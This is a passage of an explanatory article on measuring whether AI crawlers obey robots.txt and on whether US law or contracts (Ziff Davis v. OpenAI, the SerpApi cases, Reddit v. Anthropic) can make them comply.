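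The measured rate of violations also depends on whether it counts requests or sites. If a fetcher makes 1,000 requests to ten sites and takes one forbidden page from each of five, it breaks the rules in 0.5% of its requests but on 50% of the sites. TollBit's "nearly half" for ChatGPT-User in Europe is a share of sites, so it can't be compared directly with the 13.26%, which is a share of requests.

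The share of all requests that are for robots.txt doesn't measure compliance at all. Suppose a study found that only 0.15% of requests were for the file. This may sound as if crawlers hardly ever consult the rules, but a crawler needs to read the file only about once a day, however many pages it then fetches. Three invented crawlers show the problem:

| Crawler | Requests for robots.txt | Allowed pages fetched | Forbidden pages fetched | Share of requests for robots.txt | Page requests that obey the rules |
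|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 666 | 0 | 0.15% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 666 | 0.15% | 0% |
| C | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% | 0% |

Crawlers A and B both produce the 0.15% figure, although A obeys every rule and B breaks one with every page it fetches. Crawler C reads robots.txt constantly but never follows it. To measure compliance, a researcher has to know which pages robots.txt disallows for each crawler and count that crawler's requests for them.

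The Duke experiment used this share as its score under the complete ban. The measure makes more sense there because every request for anything other than robots.txt broke the rule, so a score of 100% means the crawler took no pages. Scores between 0% and 100% are harder to interpret. PerplexityBot's 20% means it requested robots.txt once for every four pages it took, not that it obeyed a fifth of the time. The researchers also left out bots that made fewer than five requests under any of the files, which could exclude a crawler that read the ban once and never came back.

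Stored copies of robots.txt cause smaller errors. A crawler that keeps its copy for the permitted 24 hours could follow the previous file for one day of each two-week period. At a steady rate of requests, that is about 7% of its visits, so this delay could explain a score of 93% but not Bytespider's 3%. Some bots may keep a copy for much longer. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently reread the file within a week. During the complete ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested the file, although some may have relied on a copy obtained in another way.

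A crawler that obeys robots.txt can appear to violate it when other bots use its name. The Duke researchers looked for bots that sent over 90% of their requests from one company's network, and treated requests under the same names from other networks as possible fakes. They found possible fakes for 18 bots, but the numbers were small, such as 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 requests and 381 of Baiduspider's 15,132. Impostors on this scale can't explain widespread non-compliance. But the university had filtered out some suspicious visitors, so a site without such filters might see more impostors. The method can also mistake requests from a company's second network for fakes.

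The companies that publish these figures have a commercial interest in what they show. TollBit and Cloudflare sell ways to charge or block bots, and alarming figures help sell them. Known Agents sells a service that keeps a site's robots.txt up to date, which is worth more if bots obey the file. The companies also see different parts of the web. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of web page requests to bots in June 2026, while the French security company Thales put bots' share of traffic at 53%. Known Agents' figure is 35% of visits.

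Undeclared crawlers are the largest gap in the evidence. Bots that the Duke researchers could recognise by name made 42% of the visits in their data. The rest came from people, bots posing as people and programs too obscure to identify. HeadlessChrome, a browser that runs without a display and is often used by scrapers, scored 1% under the complete ban, but its name isn't enough to tell who was running it or why. According to TollBit (2026), many companies that sell scraping services don't follow robots.txt by default. A developer that buys pages from such a company could train on pages that their owners had closed to all crawlers, even if its own crawler always complied.

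## Does US law make a training crawler obey robots.txt?

None of the US laws that site owners have used against crawlers mentions robots.txt. To enforce a refusal in that file, an owner has to bring a claim that exists for another purpose and prove something besides the refusal.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Does a robots.txt refusal help? |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention (section 1201) | A technical measure controlled access to a copyrighted work, with the copyright owner's authority, and the operator got around it | Not as the measure itself, though it can show that the operator knew of the objection |
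| Computer intrusion (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | The operator accessed a computer without authorisation, usually causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Very little if the page is open to the public |
| Trespass to chattels | The operator interfered with the server without permission and, at least in California, caused harm | It shows the lack of permission but not the harm |
| Copyright infringement | The plaintiff owns the work and the defendant copied it | It answers a defence of implied licence, but not one of fair use |

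### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 online publications and brands, including CNET, IGN, Mashable and PCMag, which produce nearly two million articles a year. It usually publishes these articles without a paywall and earns money from advertising, licensing and commissions on products that readers buy. In April 2025 it sued OpenAI in Delaware, and the case later joined a group of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York.

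In its complaint, Ziff Davis (2025) alleged that GPTBot kept copying its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. The company said it had written to OpenAI about its claims in February and May 2024. Crawling increased after Ziff Davis sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to court filings described in The Decoder's *Ziff Davis pushes to erase ChatGPT models trained on its articles*.

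OpenAI's lawyers disputed this in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). They noted that the publisher's graphs were labelled "GPTBot Activity" and might only show the crawler reading robots.txt. They also quoted an article from Mashable, one of the plaintiffs, that called the file a "suggestion rather than a hard rule". The allegation is hard to reconcile with the two controlled studies in which GPTBot obeyed a complete ban, though neither study used a large commercial publisher's site. The judge did not have to settle the dispute, because a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true when it considers a motion to dismiss.

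Ziff Davis's claim under section 1201 had two elements. The first was that robots.txt is a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, a measure does this if a visitor ordinarily has to apply information, such as a password, or a process or treatment, such as decryption, with the copyright owner's authority, to get to the work. The second was that OpenAI circumvented the measure, which means descrambling or decrypting the work, or bypassing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority.

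On 15 December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) held that Ziff Davis's claim failed on both elements. He wrote that robots.txt no more controls access to a page than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can reach the page just by "impertinently disregarding the request". Circumvention requires an action that disables the measure, comparable to decrypting a work or breaking into a computer, and Ziff Davis had alleged only that OpenAI ignored an instruction. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), on Barry Sookman's blog, describes this as the first such decision in AI copyright litigation.

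Ziff Davis had relied on the *Healthcare Advocates* ruling, but Judge Stein distinguished that case in a footnote because the Wayback Machine had withheld the pages that the robots.txt file covered. A robots.txt file can therefore matter under section 1201 if a server enforces it, but the server, not the file, then blocks access.

Ziff Davis had also asked to amend its complaint to allege that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use robots.txt against GPTBot, that its employees then found that compliance hindered their work, and that the company reconfigured the crawler to bypass the file. Three days after his first ruling, Judge Stein refused because the changes would not save the claim. Robots.txt affects a crawler only if the crawler's maker programs it to read the file and comply. Ziff Davis's assertion that all reputable operators do this did not change the result.

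The new allegations would have helped more with the second element, since reprogramming a crawler is at least an affirmative act. The judge did not reconsider that element because the first had already failed. His reasoning on the first element fits the statute well, because robots.txt, unlike encryption, does not block a program that ignores it. Reputable crawlers may comply by default, but their operators chose that default and a site owner cannot impose it.

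The ruling covers only section 1201. Eric Goldman's blog points out that it leaves open whether any other law requires a crawler to honour robots.txt. Goldman thought the section 1201 claim was an overreach from the start, but he expects scrapers to cite the ruling elsewhere as a reason to treat the file as legally irrelevant. The decision also did not end most of the lawsuit. OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss the main claims, which allege that it infringed copyright by training on the articles and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

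### Claims that rely on a real barrier

A plaintiff can avoid the problem in *Ziff Davis* by pointing to a barrier that does stop requests. Two lawsuits against SerpApi try this, both relying on Google's SearchGuard.

The company SerpApi sends automated queries to Google and sells the results to customers that include Perplexity. Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop this kind of copying. SearchGuard sends unfamiliar visitors a "challenge", a piece of code that an ordinary browser runs without the user noticing. It blocks programs that send queries on a huge scale, because they usually can't solve the challenge. SerpApi allegedly got through by making its queries look human, and by solving a challenge once and sharing the resulting pass with other machines.

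Reddit, the discussion site, sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025. Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi to collect extracts of Reddit posts from Google's search results for use in its answers. Reddit (2025) said in its complaint that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. The dispute concerns grounding, not training, but section 1201 does not depend on what the copier does with the page.

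The federal court in New York let Reddit's main section 1201 claims against both companies proceed on 31 July 2026, as Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* reports. The defendants had argued that a measure can't control access to something that anyone can view in a browser. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house for its residents but not for other visitors. The court also held that Perplexity could be liable for circumvention itself, not only SerpApi as the tool's supplier, because Perplexity allegedly set up and ran the searches.

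Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?*, written before the July ruling, explains that SearchGuard is the barrier in this case, while Reddit's robots.txt file mainly helps to show that the scrapers knew Reddit had not authorised them.

Reddit lost the part of its section 1201 case brought under section 1201(b), which covers tools for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights after someone has gained access. The court held that SearchGuard doesn't qualify as such a measure, because it stops visitors from reaching content but does not control what they do with it. Many owners want to let a crawler copy their content for search but not let the same copy be used for training. They can't make that distinction with a barrier of this kind any better than they can with a Disallow line.

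Google's own case against SerpApi has gone worse. Google sued in California in December 2025, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes two reasons. First, many search results pages contain no copyrighted content, so SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when it guards them. Google could not refile that part of the case. Second, for pages that do include copyrighted material, such as a photograph Google has licensed, Google had not alleged facts showing that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owner's permission.

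Google filed a narrower complaint in August, naming four sources of permission: a licence from Reddit, agreements with two unidentified companies, and its own Privacy Policy. SerpApi (2026) replied that Google had not quoted any licence terms and that its only examples of protected content were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. It added that the Ruth photograph dated from 1921 and was in the public domain. On 9 November the judge dismissed the case again. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she rejected all four sources and called the allegations about one of the unnamed partners "bare and conclusory".

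Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google had until 30 November to file a third version of its complaint, or the court would dismiss the case permanently. Schwartz stresses that the judge did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful.

Although the two courts reached different results, both accepted that disguising automated queries as human ones can be circumvention, and both required the barrier to have the copyright owner's authority. They disagreed on how much the plaintiff had to allege about that authority. Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, including a duty to protect the content from unauthorised access. Google, according to SerpApi, had mostly quoted Reddit's description of the agreement. Both courts ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations and had not yet tested the facts.

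A newspaper that puts a similar challenge in front of its own archive would have a simpler case than Google, because it owns the articles and can authorise the barrier itself. A forum would need permission from the users who wrote the posts, which Reddit said its user agreement provides. It is harder to say how strong the barrier has to be. If the small newspaper's server refuses ExampleBot by name and ExampleBot returns identifying itself as Chrome, the disguise resembles what SerpApi allegedly did. But a court would have to decide whether a check that a visitor can pass by changing one line of text "effectively controls" access.

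Plaintiffs have good reason to sue under Section 1201 when they can, because it allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi calculated that the minimum, applied to Google's count of its queries, would come to $7.06 trillion. Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must connect the circumvention to copyright infringement. If not, an operator that broke through a barrier could be liable even if its copying was fair use.

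### Is ignoring the file a form of hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Two court decisions make it hard for a site owner to argue that robots.txt withdraws authorisation from the crawlers it names.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against department policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. It described the test as whether the "gates" to a part of the computer are up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical limits count as gates or contracts and policies can too.

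The following year, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, applied this test to a scraper in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt file prohibited automated access except by approved crawlers such as Google's, and LinkedIn had also sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court reasoned that a page open to anyone with a browser has no gates, so visiting it is probably not access "without authorization", even after the owner objects. It contrasted such pages with ones that require a username and password.

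hiQ was not a final judgment on this point. The court was deciding whether LinkedIn had to let the scraping continue during the lawsuit, and it found only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the statute. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit also don't have to follow it. But its reasoning leaves little room for robots.txt, since LinkedIn had done considerably more than post a file. *Ziff Davis* makes the argument harder still. Goldman suggests that if robots.txt doesn't control access for the purposes of section 1201, a court may doubt that it is a gate under *Van Buren* either.

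State computer laws can be broader. Bloomberg Government's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge let the website Famous Birthdays proceed with a claim against Passes, an influencer-marketing company it accused of scraping its site. The claim was brought under California's computer-access statute, which prohibits certain uses of data "without permission". The judge relied on the allegation that Passes had bypassed technical measures, so the ruling does not help an owner who has only posted a request.

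### Trespass and the need for harm

Robots.txt is more useful in a claim for trespass to chattels, because the owner must show that the crawler lacked permission. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, the court counted the refusal in eBay's robots.txt file as one of several warnings. Reddit included a trespass claim in a separate June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic. The *hiQ* court also mentioned trespass as a possible remedy for owners who cannot use the federal hacking law.

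A trespass claim is difficult because the site must show harm. Under the California Supreme Court's ruling in *Intel v. Hamidi*, that means harm to the server, and a crawler can copy valuable articles without damaging or slowing it. The trade publication Digiday reports that the travel news site Skift still recorded about 60,000 visits a week from GPTBot after disallowing it. That averages one request every ten seconds, roughly a twelfth of the rate at which Bidder's Edge visited eBay in 1999, and modern servers can usually handle it.

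Dozens of AI crawlers visiting a site at once may slow it down or raise its hosting bills. The eBay court considered the risk that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge, so the combined load is relevant to whether a court should order one crawler to stop. But to win damages, the site's owner would still have to link some of the harm to the operator it is suing. Server logs would help if they recorded the crawler's real name.

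Owners can't avoid these requirements by claiming more generally that a developer took something unfairly. The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are essentially complaints about copying. For that reason, Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust-enrichment claim against OpenAI, and the court in Reddit's case against SerpApi dismissed similar claims. A trespass claim is more likely to survive because it depends on what the crawler did to the server, which the owner must then prove.

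### Copyright and the owner's refusal

A copyright claim does not depend on how the defendant reached the page. The plaintiff must own the work, show that the defendant copied it and, if the work is American, usually have registered it before suing. The defendant's state of mind doesn't matter for liability. A copyright owner can therefore sue a developer that trained on somebody else's dataset and never sent a crawler to the site, while the other three claims target whoever requested the page or got past the barrier. Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI scraped its sites directly and also used existing collections of web pages.

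A copyright owner only has to prove copying, so the owner does not have to show that it refused crawlers in robots.txt. That refusal matters when the defendant raises a defence and when the court sets damages.

One defence is that the owner gave permission by leaving the site open, as the court found in *Field v. Google*. A refusal posted before the copying contradicts this. Frankfurt Kurnit calls robots.txt potentially "powerful evidence that no implied license to crawl or train exists", but warns that a silent or very permissive file may look like an invitation. An owner who blocks ten crawlers by name and leaves the rest open also allows an eleventh operator to argue that it had permission. Silence is weak evidence of permission for anything OpenAI copied before August 2023, because sites had no published way to refuse it until then.

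Fair use is a different kind of defence because it excuses copying the owner has not permitted. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked permission to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released its version after the publisher refused. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission.

An owner might argue instead that ignoring robots.txt shows bad faith. In 2006, the *Field* court gave Google credit for honouring refusals. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court doubted whether bad faith has any place in the analysis, so honouring refusals now carries less weight.

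Three rulings from 2025 show what trial judges considered more important in AI training cases:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected fair use. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a competing legal search tool. An appeals court agreed to review the decision before trial.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.
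- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, because the authors had not produced adequate evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He added that better evidence would often lead to the opposite result.

The judges in these three cases considered the purpose of the copying, where the copies came from and how the use affected the market. None of the decisions depended on a website's opt-out, although the owners had all objected to the use by the time they sued.

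Because the *Bartz* ruling judged how Anthropic got its copies separately from the training, a publisher could try to compare pages taken in defiance of robots.txt with pirated books. The comparison is not very strong, because a pirate library has no right to distribute the books, whereas the publisher's own server sent the crawler the page. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but not settle the question. After *Ziff Davis*, it is hard to describe a page as illegally accessed merely because a robots.txt file disallowed it. A page taken from behind a paywall would fit that description much better.

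Robots.txt refusals may matter more as evidence of a market. The court in *Field* inferred that no market existed for cached pages partly because almost nobody had opted out. Many publishers have opted out of AI training, and some lifted their bans after selling OpenAI a licence, which points to a market. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria declined to count lost training fees as harm. Counting them would assume that owners are entitled to those fees, which is what a fair use ruling is supposed to decide. Judge Bibas did count the potential market for training data. If appeals courts adopt his view, a robots.txt refusal combined with a record of licensing could become useful evidence.

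A refusal most directly affects damages. If an owner registered its works in time, a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose the newspaper individually registered 200 articles, and ExampleBot's operator copied them all despite a Disallow line. If the fair use defence fails, the newspaper could recover between $150,000 and $6 million, or up to $30 million if the infringement was wilful.

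Wilfulness generally means that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. A log showing that ExampleBot read the file and then fetched the disallowed articles would prove that its operator had notice of the objection, but not that the operator knew the copying was illegal, especially after two judges had found AI training to be fair use. A personal letter listing the articles, like the ones Ziff Davis says it sent to OpenAI, is stronger evidence than a file that a machine read. A developer that downloaded the same articles in a filtered archive may never have seen the refusal. It could still owe ordinary damages, but the newspaper would need other evidence of wilfulness.

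## Can terms of use or a developer's own promise create the obligation?

A contract can forbid things that the law otherwise allows. If a crawler's operator has agreed to stay off a website, the website's owner does not have to show that the crawler got past a barrier or slowed the server. The operator also can't rely on fair use, because it is a defence to copyright claims and not to contract claims, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. But the owner has to prove that the operator agreed, and copyright law may stop a court from enforcing the agreement.

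### How does a visitor accept a website's terms?

The safest method for the owner is a clickwrap, in which the visitor ticks a box or clicks "I agree", because courts usually enforce these. With a sign-in-wrap, a line near the registration button says that anyone who signs up accepts the terms, and enforcement depends on how noticeable that line is. A browsewrap only links to the terms, which say that using the site counts as acceptance.

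A browsewrap can bind visitors who knew about the terms, or should have known because the site displayed them prominently, if they then did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link on every page was not enough when nothing else drew the customer's attention to it.

A training crawler normally encounters only browsewrap terms, because it has no account. Even if it downloads the terms, it stores them with everything else it collects, and perhaps nobody reads them.

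In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the court held a company to terms it had never clicked to accept. Register.com sold domain names and had to let the public look up who owned each one. Verio, which sold web hosting, ran a program that looked up new owners every day to market its services to them. Each reply came with terms that prohibited mass marketing. Verio argued that it saw the terms only after receiving the data.

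The court accepted that this might excuse a first visit. But it compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and notices the price sign only on the way out. After a few days, that person knows the apples cost money and accepts the price by taking another.

Verio admitted that it knew the terms, so the decision is most useful against an operator that knows them too. The newspaper could send its terms to ExampleBot's operator, who would then have trouble claiming ignorance if the crawler returned. A Disallow line gives the operator notice of the owner's objection but not of a contract.

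### Crawlers that never log in

LinkedIn couldn't rely on computer-intrusion law to stop hiQ from copying public profiles, but in November 2022 Judge Edward Chen held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibits scraping. hiQ had used LinkedIn's services and accepted the agreement, and its contractors had created false accounts. The judge left for trial whether LinkedIn had given up its rights by tolerating the scraping for years. The companies settled a month later, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

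Chang and He cite the case to support treating robots.txt as part of a site's terms, because LinkedIn required crawlers to "abide by the terms of LinkedIn's robots.txt". The order they quote dates from April 2021, more than a year before the ruling on breach. It shows how an owner can write the file into a contract, but not that the later ruling depended on the file.

In January 2024 the same judge ruled for Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, on a contract claim brought by Meta. Bright Data had accounts with Meta's Facebook and Instagram. When Meta told it to stop scraping, Bright Data closed the accounts and kept collecting public pages without logging in. McCarthy explains why Meta lost the claim in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*.

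Judge Chen found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and read Meta's terms as covering only "users", meaning account holders. Facebook's 2009 terms had covered anyone who accessed the site, "whether or not you are a registered member", but Meta had since removed that clause. While Bright Data had accounts, it used them for marketing, which was unrelated to its logged-out scraping. Meta also pointed to a clause that kept the scraping ban in force after an account closed, but the judge refused to enforce a ban with no end date.

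McCarthy expected an appeal, but Meta dropped the case the following month. The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so another site could avoid part of the problem by writing terms that cover all visitors. The owner would still have to show that a logged-out visitor knew of the terms and accepted them.

Judge Chen also wrote that Meta had "left the gate open" by not putting everything behind a password. The ruling doesn't resolve whether a robots.txt exclusion or a block on Bright Data's network addresses would have closed the gate, a question Goldman raises in comments on McCarthy's post.

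### When copyright law overrides the contract

Contract claims arise under state law, and section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights equivalent to copyright. A contract claim survives preemption only if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

Genius, a website where music fans post transcriptions of song lyrics, ran into this rule when it sued Google. It suspected that Google's search results displayed lyrics copied from its site, so it hid a pattern in its transcriptions by alternating straight and curly apostrophes. The pattern turned up on Google, which got its lyrics from the company LyricFind. Genius did not own the songs, so it sued both companies for breaking its terms of use. Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings, LLC v. Google LLC* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit,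 which covers New York, upheld the dismissal of the contract claim because a promise not to copy the lyrics was too similar to copyright.

Other courts are more receptive to contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that "a simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the people who agreed to it while copyright binds everyone. The Second Circuit's decision in *ML Genius* is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC*), so the disagreement among the courts remains.

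X, formerly Twitter, lost to Bright Data in May 2024 for a related reason. Judge William Alsup divided X's contract claim into two parts. The part about Bright Data's access to X's systems failed because X had not alleged any damage from the access. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes Alsup's explanation that a breach without damage "is not actionable" in California. Copyright law overrode the other part, which concerned copying and selling public posts.

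On the second part, Judge Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would interfere with what Congress meant copyright law to do, a test called conflict preemption. He did not ask whether the terms were equivalent to copyright. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Goldman's blog, points out that this approach avoided Ninth Circuit decisions that had let contract claims survive under section 301.

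X's users own what they post and give X only a non-exclusive licence. The judge wrote that X was "exercising a copyright owner's right to exclude where it has no such right" (quoted in Courthouse News). Another of his reasons was that X's terms would have stopped Bright Data and its customers from making fair use of the posts, according to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024).

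Under the X ruling, a term about copying is more likely to be preempted than a term about access, because it looks more like copyright. But a term about copying protects what the site wants to sell, while breaking a term about access may do little measurable harm.

| Term the crawler's operator broke | Risk of preemption | Loss the site could claim |
|---|---|---|
| No automated access | Lower | Server and delivery costs, often small |
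| No copying or AI training | Higher | Lost licence fees, possibly large |
| Delete posts that users delete | Lower | Damage to users' privacy, hard to price |

How the contract forms involves a similar tradeoff. Terms that bind everyone who loads a page can reach more crawlers, but they no longer resemble the simple two-party contract in *ProCD*. Requiring a click on "I agree" makes the terms look more like an ordinary bargain but misses most crawlers. Neither approach binds a developer that never visited the site and downloaded its pages in somebody else's dataset.

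Platforms with a non-exclusive licence to their users' posts have the greatest need for contract claims, because they can't sue for copyright infringement as newspapers often can over the articles they own, which are most of what they publish. The platforms' lack of ownership also makes their contract claims look like an attempt to get copyright protection by another route.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

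Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, but it has no such deal with Anthropic. On 4 June 2025 it sued Anthropic in state court in San Francisco for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It did not claim copyright infringement. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the claims and promised to defend itself "vigorously".

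Reddit's user agreement prohibits scraping without written consent. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) argues that Anthropic accepted the agreement every time its bots visited the site. It cites a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers named more than fifty Reddit communities as sources of high-quality training data. It also alleges that Anthropic's bots returned more than 100,000 times after an Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2024 that Reddit had been on the company's "block list" since mid-May.

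Acceptance is the weakest part of the contract claim. Reddit's terms cover anyone "accessing or using" the site, so they avoid the gap that defeated Meta. But Goldman had to scroll to find the link to them, at the bottom of a side column on Reddit's home page. In his comments on McCarthy (2025), *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*, he says that a browsewrap like this is not a contract. McCarthy adds that a few courts have held sophisticated businesses to online terms without proof that they had read them, but none in California.

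Frankfurt Kurnit thinks Reddit may do better than a site suing a consumer, because Anthropic is a sophisticated company that allegedly knew about the terms. Reddit says Anthropic kept scraping after Reddit told it that doing so violated the user agreement. If Reddit can prove this, it could apply the reasoning in *Register.com* to everything Anthropic collected after the warning. That would not help much with the data behind the 2021 paper.

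Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she found that the user agreement's limits on methods of access, and its protection of Reddit's technical systems, went beyond copyright. She also wrote in the order that the two companies are "contractually bound" by the agreement.

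The judge was deciding only which court should hear the case, so that sentence is not a ruling for Reddit on acceptance. Rijo notes that the judge's statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The rules also favoured Reddit, because a federal court must send a case back to state court if it has any doubt about its power to hear it.

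The order did not settle preemption either. Reddit had stressed the difference between complete preemption, which lets a defendant move a case to federal court, and ordinary preemption, a defence that a state court can consider. Anthropic raised the defence in a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reported that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. The press had not reported a ruling by early December.

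The privacy argument concerns deleted posts. When a user deletes a post, Reddit automatically notifies its licensees and requires them to remove it too. Reddit says Anthropic's scraping bypasses this system and makes it harder to keep its promises to users. McCarthy considered this Reddit's best claim from the start, because it is about more than copying. It wouldn't help a newspaper much, because newspapers don't usually promise their writers that AI companies will delete their work.

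Reddit would also have to prove its losses. It pays outside companies to deliver its pages and says each unwanted request adds to the bill. If each of the 100,000 visits delivered one megabyte, at five cents per gigabyte, the total would be about $5. The licence fees Reddit says it lost would be far larger, but they are payment for use of the posts, which is the part of the claim that most resembles copyright.

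### Can robots.txt itself be the offer?

If robots.txt were a contract, a site owner would not need to prove that anyone had seen a separate page of terms. Chang and He argue that it can be one. They compare sending in a crawler to putting a coin in a parking machine, because both acts accept the terms without a word. They cite *Century 21 v. Rogers* (2011), in which a Canadian court held that a company could not avoid liability by automating its visits. Someone who programs a crawler to read robots.txt knows what the file is for, so the operator has better notice than a link at the bottom of a page would give.

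Each side of a contract must also give something of value, called consideration. Chang and He say that a site gains visibility when it lets crawlers in. This is true of search, but a training crawler sends no visitors. They also argue that the pages themselves are valuable, citing the developers' profits. But the pages can count as consideration only if the robots.txt file offers them to the crawler.

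The small newspaper's file lets GPTBot crawl /press/ but nothing else. A court could perhaps read this as permission to take the press releases on condition that GPTBot leaves the other pages alone. An owner whose file contains only "Disallow: /" offers GPTBot nothing, so the theory is weakest for owners who refuse all access.

If reading robots.txt created a contract, operators would also have a reason to program their crawlers to skip the file, since that would avoid the contract.

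A Chinese court considered the question in a dispute between two search companies, Baidu and Qihoo. Baidu's robots.txt excluded Qihoo's crawler, which copied Baidu's pages anyway. The court held that the file was a unilateral declaration, not a contract, but still ruled against Qihoo on this point because ignoring the file breached the industry's commercial ethics. The court took Qihoo's own robots.txt file as a sign that Qihoo recognised the convention.

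A US site owner might try something similar under unfair-competition law, but Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that Reddit's unfair-competition claim against Perplexity and SerpApi failed because it was preempted.

The more practical approach is to mention robots.txt in the site's terms, as LinkedIn did and Frankfurt Kurnit recommends. A rule against fetching disallowed pages limits access, so it is less vulnerable to preemption than a ban on training. But the crawler's operator must still have accepted the terms.

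### Can an owner enforce a developer's promise?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said publicly that their crawlers follow robots.txt. A site owner who relies on such a statement does not have to show that the developer accepted the owner's terms, because the statement is the developer's own.

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises that are not part of a contract. The promise must be clear, and the other side must have lost something by relying on it in a way that was reasonable and that the promisor could foresee. Suppose the newspaper planned to block GPTBot at its server, then read OpenAI's documentation and decided that a Disallow line would be enough. If GPTBot copied the archive anyway, the newspaper could argue that it had relied on OpenAI's promise when it decided not to block the crawler.

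Most owners would find reliance hard to prove. Someone who pasted a list of crawler names into robots.txt may never have read OpenAI's documentation or considered a stronger block. Reliance also becomes less reasonable once an owner suspects that the company is breaking its word. Ziff Davis wanted to add allegations to its complaint that OpenAI promoted robots.txt and then bypassed it. Those allegations would fit a promissory estoppel claim better than a circumvention claim, at least for the period before Ziff Davis began complaining to OpenAI in 2024.

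Under deception law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It has applied this power to a company's description of a technical opt-out. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC alleged that the company had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its advertising cookies, and had then placed the cookies anyway.

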